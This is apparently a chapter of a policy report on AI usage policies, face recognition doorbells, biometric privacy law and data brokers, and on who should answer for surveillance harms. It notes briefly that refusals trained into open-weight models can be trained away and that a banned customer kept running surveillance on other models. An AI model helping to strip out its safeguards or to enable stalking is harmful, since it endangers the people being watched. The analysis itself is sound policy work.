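### Who can set enforcement in motion

The person being watched would be the best source of complaints, but rarely knows that a chatbot was involved. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) invites reports from outsiders as well as users, and promises to review them as quickly as possible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this by posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reporting harmful replies from ChatGPT. According to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one report got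 a response. The reports concerned content such as self-harm and eating disorders, so the result is weak evidence about how OpenAI handles privacy complaints. A woman whose ex-partner used a chatbot to find her would also have a harder time reporting it than the test user did, because she has no copy of the chatbot's reply to send to the company.

Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the companies' own software. Anthropic warns business customers when bad behaviour across their whole account passes certain thresholds, so one stalker among a popular app's many users may never trigger a warning. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, people who repeatedly violate the policy can lose access to their Google account as well as to Google's AI products. For most people, losing the account is a far heavier penalty than losing a chatbot, though it applies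 only after repeated, confirmed violations.

OpenAI used to require approval in advance, which is closer to how a warrant works. Its changelog shows that developers had to submit their apps for review and, until October 2022, wait for approval. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register apps and relied on monitoring for violations instead. Reviewing every app would hardly be possible now that people can build one in an afternoon. But the change removed the only check that applied to all customers before harm occurred, and OpenAI has since restored prior approval only for police and security work.

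### Verified access and identity checks

Some of the companies are bringing back a form of prior review for other risky uses. They loosen safeguards for customers who prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic has such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes "Trusted Access" arrangements on cyber defence with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, several European countries and EU institutions.

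These schemes suit fields with recognizable professionals, such as security firms, which can show a contract with the client whose network they are testing. Neither company describes an equivalent for people with a good reason to identify someone, such as reporters or the clinics that examine survivors' phones. Even if they did, the fit would be awkward, because Anthropic permits security work with the system owner's authorization, and a survivor's phone may belong to the partner she left.

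Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask for a passport or other government document together with a selfie. An outside company, Persona, does the checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the software turns the selfie into a facial geometry template and compares it with the document. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the checks apply only to a small number of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal.

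When somebody seems to have broken the policy against collecting biometric data without permission, enforcing it thus leads to the collection of that person's biometric data. But Persona's check is much less intrusive than scanning everyone who enters a shop, because it is a one-to-one comparison of a face with a document the user supplied, and the user knows about it. Consent is the weak point, because a user who refuses may lose the account. Australia's regulator doubts that consent is voluntary when refusing has negative consequences, and these may be serious for a freelancer whose work depends on Claude.

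The data also has to stay safe. The Next Web reports that a separate security incident exposed roughly 2,500 Persona files on a US government-authorized server, though their contents are not fully known. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected.

An identity check establishes who a user is but not why they want to find someone, so a violent ex-husband with a valid passport can pass it. The check still deters some people, because the company knows their names, and helps to catch others, because the police could later ask for those names. It is hardest on people with the most reason to hide. Ella, who changed her name to escape a stalker, would have to send her new identity documents and a photo of her face to yet another company just because her questions about tracking people had been flagged.

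### Where the policies stop

An AI company's usage policy binds only its own customers. Facewatch, PimEyes and the makers of stalkerware run their own software and do not need a chatbot to match a face or copy text messages. OpenAI's ban on face databases, for example, does not remove any pictures from PimEyes. The policies affect these businesses only if they use a coding agent to improve their products or if someone uses an agent to search their sites.

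Usage policies are also hard to enforce on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The maker can attach a licence with similar terms, but it cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, and it has no account to close. It can train the model to refuse some requests, but anyone with some skill can train the refusals away. After Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, the surveillance platform kept running because the agency had other models on its own computers.

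The gap is narrower for people who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can set its own terms and cut customers off. It is widest for people with a powerful computer, some patience and a reason to hide what they are doing. A bored colleague who gets a refusal from ChatGPT may well not bother to install an open-weight model, so the large companies' policies restore some practical obscurity.

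The same gap helps people whom a usage policy treats badly. A newsroom can run an open-weight model on confidential files without showing them to a company, and a clinic for survivors can do the same with a client's messages. If the gap could be closed completely, they could use AI only in ways that a few companies chose to allow.

Those companies also change the rules on their own. Anthropic's version history lists five versions in just over three years, and OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries since February 2021. Both companies gave customers about a month's notice of their latest versions. The people whom customers might watch were not specifically notified and had no vote on the changes.

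Some revisions loosen the rules. Rijo reports that Anthropic's 2026 text dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign that uses Claude to tailor its messages to what it knows about each voter now falls under the general rules on tracking and profiles, which may well allow it. One reasonable argument for the change is that canvassers also adapt what they say to the person at the door. But legislators who weaken a protection have to vote in public and can lose their seats over it. In Bovens's terms, the company is a forum for its customers, because it can question them and impose consequences, but it has no general forum to which it must justify its rules.

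### Exceptions that governments can negotiate

Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if the company judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires approval before anyone uses its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from late 2025 shows that the company then required approval only for national security and intelligence, so police needed no special approval until November 2026. OpenAI's requirement appears stricter than Anthropic's exception because it bars police forces that have not sought approval. But a police force with approval may do things that remain forbidden to everyone else.

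There is a good case for treating governments differently. A detective with a warrant has satisfied a judge, and an AI company has no obvious right to overrule that judge. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. The company also promises not to support mass domestic surveillance, or decisions about a person's liberty made without proper human judgement.

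Under its definition of mass domestic surveillance, OpenAI rules out collection and monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a programme that a statute authorizes and limits could be allowed. In the United States, an agency may be able to buy personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. It is not clear whether OpenAI would call that unauthorized. The principles separately rule out retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and disadvantaging them based on sensitive traits that the AI has inferred. These rules would matter to the observers of immigration raids who say that officials punished them.

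OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon raises the same doubt. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI names mass domestic surveillance as one of its red lines for the contract and criticizes other laboratories for relying primarily on usage policies in national security work. The passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to its safety and oversight protocols. Red lines in a contract are stronger than a policy that the company can rewrite at will, but they restrain a government less if that government interprets what is lawful.

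Governments can also pressure the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after it refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The Next Web reports that by June, President Trump no longer regarded Anthropic as a national security threat. A harassment victim who thinks the unmasking rule is unfair can write to customer support, but has far less leverage than a government.

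The objection that rules on surveillance tend to leave the state with tools the public loses therefore applies to usage policies too, and in one respect more strongly. When Congress or Erie County exempts officials, anyone can read the exemption. OpenAI compares its handling of government requests to the common law, in which earlier decisions guide later ones. Courts publish those decisions, partly so that people outside the case can object, but OpenAI commits only to sharing its precedents internally.

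OpenAI's policy says it may grant exceptions to "specific partners" whose uses benefit society, after looking at the safeguards. These partners don't have to be governments, and a charity for survivors or a newsroom could fit that description, but the only example OpenAI gives is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. An AI company could narrow the gap by inviting such organizations to apply and letting them vouch for the people they help. Ella could then ask a clinic she already trusts to check whether her new address is online, without having to give the AI company her passport.

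## Who should answer for harm: users, venues, makers and platforms

When Byron Long complained about a theft accusation that the shop's own footage disproved, Facewatch replied that its users must confirm their own reports. PimEyes likewise tells customers to search only for themselves, and Amazon leaves it to the owners of its Ring doorbells to ask visitors for consent. Each company makes the user responsible for preventing harm or putting it right. That is sometimes fair, but it does little good if the user cannot carry out that duty or the victim cannot find the user.

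### The householder

European data protection law does not apply to what someone does in "a purely personal or household activity". Without this household exemption, anyone with an address book or family photo album would have to justify it to a regulator. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show where the exemption ends.

*Lindqvist* (2003) concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a religious teacher in a Swedish parish who made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described 18 colleagues, mostly in a joking tone, and mentioned that one was working half-time after injuring her foot. Lindqvist took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues disliked them, but Sweden still prosecuted her. The Court held that the exemption covers only private and family life, which does not include publishing on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can read the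 data.

In *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a camera whose recordings stayed at home. František Ryneš, a Czech householder, had fixed it under his eaves after vandals repeatedly broke his windows. It covered his front door, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke another window with a catapult, the police used the recording to identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. *Bringing data protection home* (Woods, 2014) quotes the Court's ruling that a camera covering "even partially, a public space" falls outside the household exemption from data protection law. But the Court also told national courts to take account of the owner's legitimate interests, such as protecting a home and family. Ryneš therefore had to obey data protection law, but could still have a lawful reason to film.

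The same applies to an ordinary video doorbell that films the pavement. Its owner can rely on an interest in security, but should film no more of the street than that requires, tell people about the camera and delete old recordings. Neighbours can enforce these duties in court. In 2021 an Oxford judge ruled against a man with Ring cameras, partly because their microphones picked up conversations from much further away than was necessary to prevent crime.

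A doorbell owner who uses face recognition loses the defence that Ryneš had, because a general interest in security does not justify processing biometric data to identify people. The owner normally needs explicit consent from everyone the doorbell scans. The British ground of preventing unlawful acts, which shops use, would hardly cover a feature for announcing friends. Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces*, which accompanied the feature's British launch, promises prompts about obtaining visitors' explicit consent where the law requires it. The owner can ask a sister for consent, but not a courier whose face the camera scans before anyone opens the door. A doorbell that sees only the owner's own garden path may still fall within the exemption, because *Ryneš* was about public space, but it scans the courier's face all the same.

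The judgments are harder to apply to smart glasses. Read literally, *Ryneš* would exclude nearly every outdoor recording from the exemption, including holiday videos, which regulators have sensibly left alone. A better test is whether the wearer is keeping watch on people or just recording an occasion. Someone who photographs strangers to identify them is watching them, and also sends their faces to a search company. The strongest case for an exemption is a wearer with face blindness whose glasses recognize only relatives and friends, provided the device immediately discards everyone else's face data. Neither judgment settles that case. In practice, a regulator will seldom hear about a single pair of glasses, so the law matters mostly when a victim already knows who was wearing them.

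The preamble to the EU's current law adds that the exemption does not protect companies that supply the means for household processing, so a gadget's maker is not automatically exempt even if the homeowner using it is.

### Is the homeowner or Amazon collecting the faces?

Ring's Familiar Faces feature reached customers in the United States in December 2025. It lets a doorbell owner name up to 50 people, so that the owner's phone displays "Emma at Front Door" instead of a generic alert. The feature is off until the owner turns it on, but the software then makes a template of every face that appears, including those of people the owner hasn't named.

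In *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident who had visited friends and relatives whose homes had Ring cameras, sued Amazon and Ring on behalf of everyone in the country whose face Ring's facial recognition feature had collected. Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* reports that the claims include intrusion on privacy, negligence and breaches of Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime laws. Google faces similar suits over its Nest cameras, and SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) reports that a judge combined three of them in September.

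Amazon treats the homeowner as the person in charge. Amazon (2025) told Senator Ed Markey that customers agree to follow the law, that the app reminds them they may need consent, and that people who want their recordings deleted should contact the device's owner. This position has some merit, because the owner decides whether to switch on the feature and which faces to name.

But Amazon decides nearly everything else. Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, that the matching happens "in the cloud, not on the device". The company sells the subscription that the feature requires, and Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas, Portland or Quebec. The company also sets how long templates last, which according to Amazon's letter is 30 days for unnamed faces. Bunnings deleted unmatched faces after about four milliseconds, and the Australian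 tribunal still counted that as collection. Ring keeps strangers' faces longer in case the owner wants to name them.

It makes sense to treat both as collecting. European law calls such parties joint controllers, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organization running a Facebook page shares responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data. Sigwalt has to rely on older and more general American law. Amazon exploits this in its motion to dismiss, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026). The company argues that the plaintiff has not shown that the system processed his own face, and that broad state laws cannot create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorize.

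The second argument is stronger. Virginia's data privacy act requires consent for processing biometric data, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. If the court let Sigwalt sue over the same conduct, it would come close to granting a right that the legislature withheld. The demand for proof is normal in a lawsuit, but it is much harder for people at the door to meet. Sigwalt could ask his friends how they set their cameras, but a passer-by would have to ask at every house on the street, and the evidence would be in Amazon's cloud.

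Deletion puts the same burden on the people scanned. The Record's *Lawmaker calls facial recognition doorbell cameras privacy nightmare* quotes Markey's office as warning that delivery drivers might need to send requests to "hundreds or thousands of homes". An Amazon driver typically makes at least 150 stops a day. If one door in fifty had facial recognition on, the driver would pass three such doors daily without knowing which ones.

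Amazon could take deletion requests in one place, but to find a driver's face at every house it would have to search all its customers' cameras for one person. Ring told EFF that it cannot do that for the police, and it would be better if the company never built the ability. A more suitable rule would require Amazon to discard every unmatched face immediately. Homeowners would then have to ask only the people they wanted to name, which they can do.

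### Suing over a faceprint

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives people two protections that Sigwalt lacks. It was written for biometric data, and it includes a private right of action, so the person harmed can sue without waiting for a regulator. A private entity must publish a schedule for keeping and destroying biometric data, and must give written notice and get written consent before collecting it. Private entities include individuals, so the act has no general household exemption. It exempts government bodies and many banks.

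In Illinois, a person whose biometric data was taken without consent does not have to prove any further harm. The state's supreme court ruled this in 2019, in a case about a boy's thumbprint at a Six Flags theme park. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and the losing company may also have to pay the claimant's lawyers. In 2023, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could in theory have claimed $500,000. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award of damages for repeated collection by the same method.

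Bystanders had sued Ring under the act years before it offered face recognition. Bloomberg Law's *Ring Loses Bid to Dismiss Biometric Claims Over Doorbell Cameras* (2022) reports that a judge let the case continue because the court could not yet tell whether Ring was able to identify individuals. MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells* reports the company's reply that none of its products used face recognition. Ring now offers the feature but not in Illinois, which EFF takes as a strong sign that it could not survive legal scrutiny there. The act therefore protects a courier in Chicago without a court ruling on the feature, while a courier in Virginia depends on Sigwalt winning.

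Another Illinois case concerns whether a company controls data that it stores but cannot read. Apple's Photos app, which users cannot uninstall, makes templates of the faces in people's pictures so that it can group the pictures by person. Apple agreed that it had neither obtained written consent nor published a retention policy, but argued that it did not possess the templates. Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*, reports that on 30 September Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected most of that argument. Apple can lock, move or delete the encrypted templates that it syncs to its servers, and that is enough for control, even without a key to read them.

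The judge did not find Apple liable. A trial must still decide whether the templates are scans of face geometry under the act, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the copies that never leave a user's device. If Apple is found not to control those copies, doorbell makers will have a reason to move face matching onto customers' devices. That would keep the faces out of one large database, but it would leave the courier with only the homeowner to complain to.

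Critics of the act say it rewards lawyers more than victims. In the largest settlement, Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 over its photo-tagging feature. The lawyers received $97.5 million. Fewer than a quarter of eligible users filed a claim, and those who did got at least $345 each. Many other suits are about fingerprint clocks that employees use to record their hours. These clocks are not covert surveillance, and employers could often have avoided the claims with a one-page consent form.

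However, no one hires a lawyer to recover $345, so without large fees the Facebook case would not have happened. The main benefit of such lawsuits goes to people who never claim anything, because companies change or withdraw products to avoid being sued. Texas leaves its biometric law to the attorney general, who obtained $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2024. The state kept the money, and Texans who want the law enforced depend on the attorney general's priorities. The objection is a good reason to cap damages for a missing form, but not to abolish the right to sue.

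Without fixed damages, a company may face no penalty, as happened in Canada. In 2018 the property company Cadillac Fairview put cameras in the directories at some of its busiest shopping malls for eight weeks to estimate how many people came and their age and gender. Software turned each face into a string of numbers. Privacy commissioners found in 2020 that the company had collected shoppers' personal information, but they imposed no penalty because it had stopped the practice and deleted the data.

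Shoppers then sued, but on 21 August 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal refused to let them sue as a class, as Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, reports. They had not shown that there were at least two identifiable members, that their claims raised common issues, or that a class action was the best way to resolve them. The court added that it was "not apparent that any damage has been occasioned". A single shopper is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit over a string of numbers, so in practice the refusal ends most of these claims. In Illinois, fixed damages would have solved the problem of proving harm, but the shoppers might still have struggled to prove who had stood in front of the cameras.

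### Shops, makers and sources of data

A venue should be responsible for what only it can do, such as checking the customer against the alert and giving a reason for turning someone away. Facewatch, or whoever else runs a shared list, should have to examine the evidence behind each entry, because other shops using the list cannot see it. The victim should not have to work out which of them failed. Under European and British data protection law, organizations that share responsibility for the same unlawful processing can already each be liable for the full compensation, and can recover a share from the others. But claiming compensation is costly. After legal fees, Warren Rajah would probably have gained less from a lawsuit than from the £75 voucher he received.

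Makers can reasonably answer for abuse they could foresee and easily prevent. SpyFone's whole business was secret monitoring, which made a ban on the company and its founder easy to justify. Apple sells a tag that people usually use to find keys, so it has a narrower duty, such as providing reliable tracking warnings that an abuser cannot secretly turn off. Regulators and courts can enforce bans and required safeguards against companies they can find. Neither helps much with general-purpose products, because a camera maker cannot know which customer is photographing an ex-wife.

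A duty may be best placed on whoever supplies the data, because a stalker who has a name still needs an address. In 1999 a New Hampshire man bought information about Amy Boyer, including where she worked, from an internet information broker called Docusearch. He went to her workplace and killed her. In 2003 the state's highest court held that such a broker owes reasonable care to the person whose information it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable result. Many brokers operate in states without an equivalent ruling.

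California tries to act earlier. Since August 2026, residents have been able to make a single deletion request through a state website, which registered data brokers must process. Ella would need one request instead of hundreds. The scheme does not cover unregistered brokers or databases that hackers have leaked.

### Seven proposals and three users

The table shows how the main proposals would apply to a national retailer with face recognition in hundreds of shops, a corner shop that rents the same system, and an individual who runs an open-weight model at home.

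| Proposal | National retailer | Corner shop | Lone individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-style duties | Can afford them | Needs the supplier to do most of the work | Little effect, because nobody inspects |
| Ban on a product or founder | Ends the scanning | Ends the scanning | Copies already downloaded keep working |
| Licence or public register | One application for the chain | Costly unless the supplier holds the licence | Would not apply |
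| Independent testing | Can test its own cameras | Relies on the supplier's test | Can alter the model after the test |
| Warning to the person watched | Signs, and a card for anyone turned away | The same, at little cost | Has no reason to give one |
| Liability for an agent's acts | Worth suing, and probably insured | One claim could close it | Liable, but hard to find and may have no money |
| Know-your-customer checks | Passes easily | Passes easily | Affected only when buying data or using a hosted service |

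Some people argue that anyone who scans a crowd should have to justify it much as the police must. Page's plan to confine live scanning to law enforcement purposes is one version of this view. *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* (Winters, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, draws a more modest version from the Rite Aid order, in which companies would collect only the data they need, notify people, train staff and submit to independent assessment. The Home Office would leave shops to existing data protection law. That position would be more convincing if the regulator had done more than advise Facewatch.

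A ban is simpler, and New York City councillors have proposed one for shops. EFF asks for opt-in consent before any business scans a face, which would amount to a ban at most shop entrances. It objects that a shop that checks every customer against a list "assumes the guilt of everyone who walks in the door". A ban burdens staff who face violence and shops that would have used the system carefully.

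Some researchers have supported licensing. In 2020, Erik Learned-Miller, Joy Buolamwini and two other computer scientists proposed a US federal office for face recognition, modelled on the regulator that approves medicines. Britain already requires a licence for contractors who watch public places through CCTV, but not for the software that now does some of this monitoring. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to enter them in a database, but private shops that use them generally will not, so customers could not look up which shops scan faces. A register of venues would fill that gap at little cost. A licence carries more risk than a register because suppliers will advertise it, as Facewatch did with the end of the regulator's investigation.

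Independent testing is the least controversial of the seven. Amazon told Markey that Ring tests its face recognition on people of different ages, genders and ethnicities, but does not publish detailed results. An outside laboratory could publish such results, though each venue would still have to record its own false alerts.

Warning people that they are being watched appeals to both followers of Brin and privacy groups, and phones already warn people about unknown AirTags. Retailers worry that warnings help thieves, though the Australian tribunal thought they could deter theft. Warnings offer no protection against someone who controls the device and wants secrecy.

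The first step for AI agents is to stop their users from blaming the software. In 2024, after a passenger relied on its chatbot's wrong account of a fare refund, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. A lettings agency should likewise be held responsible if its AI agent wrongly records a stranger's depression as an applicant's.

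There is more disagreement about whether the model's maker should pay too. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. Opponents of such liability argue that makers would restrict useful tools and that small developers could not afford insurance. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software sold from 9 December 2026, but the rules do not treat a breach of privacy alone as damage, and they exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone whom an agent wrongly unmasked would therefore often get nothing under those rules unless the exposure caused an injury or a recognized psychological illness.

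Know-your-customer checks are better aimed at people who buy personal data than at people who use chatbots. American credit bureaus may sell a credit report only to someone with a permitted purpose, and in December 2024 the consumer finance regulator proposed extending the same law to many data brokers. Financial technology companies objected that this would obstruct fraud checks, and the regulator, under new leadership, withdrew the plan in May 2025. A purpose check would have stopped some of the men looking for women like Ella, although others would have lied. It also has an advantage over the identity checks that AI companies run on flagged users, because the person buying the address has to prove something, rather than the woman in hiding.

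### Where the costs fall

Most of these duties cost about the same however large the user is. If an independent test costs £20,000, a chain with 500 shops pays £40 per shop, while a corner shop would have to pay the full amount and will probably skip the test. A supplier with 5,000 customers could spread the same cost at £4 each. The supplier should therefore handle testing, review of entries and security, and the shop should keep the duties that need someone present: the sign, the second look at the customer, and the card explaining a refusal. This would favour large suppliers over new ones, which is a drawback when one company already runs so much of the British market.

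If nobody assigns these burdens, they fall on the people being watched. Drivers have to write to homeowners, and shoppers have to send identity documents to Facewatch. Markey pointed out that Ring's opt-in gives only the device's owner a choice.

A person acting alone bears almost none of the burden. Suppose a man photographs his neighbour's visitors from an upstairs window and uses a downloaded model to match them at home against pictures he saved from a village Facebook page. Under *Ryneš* he has probably lost the household exemption, and in Illinois the visitors could sue him. But there is no supplier to test, no licence to revoke, no account to close and no broker involved. A purpose check on face search sites and data brokers would limit what he could find out about people whose pictures he did not already have. The visitors he can name may not learn what he has done until one of their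 husbands receives a message, and the police would have no reason to look at his computer before then.
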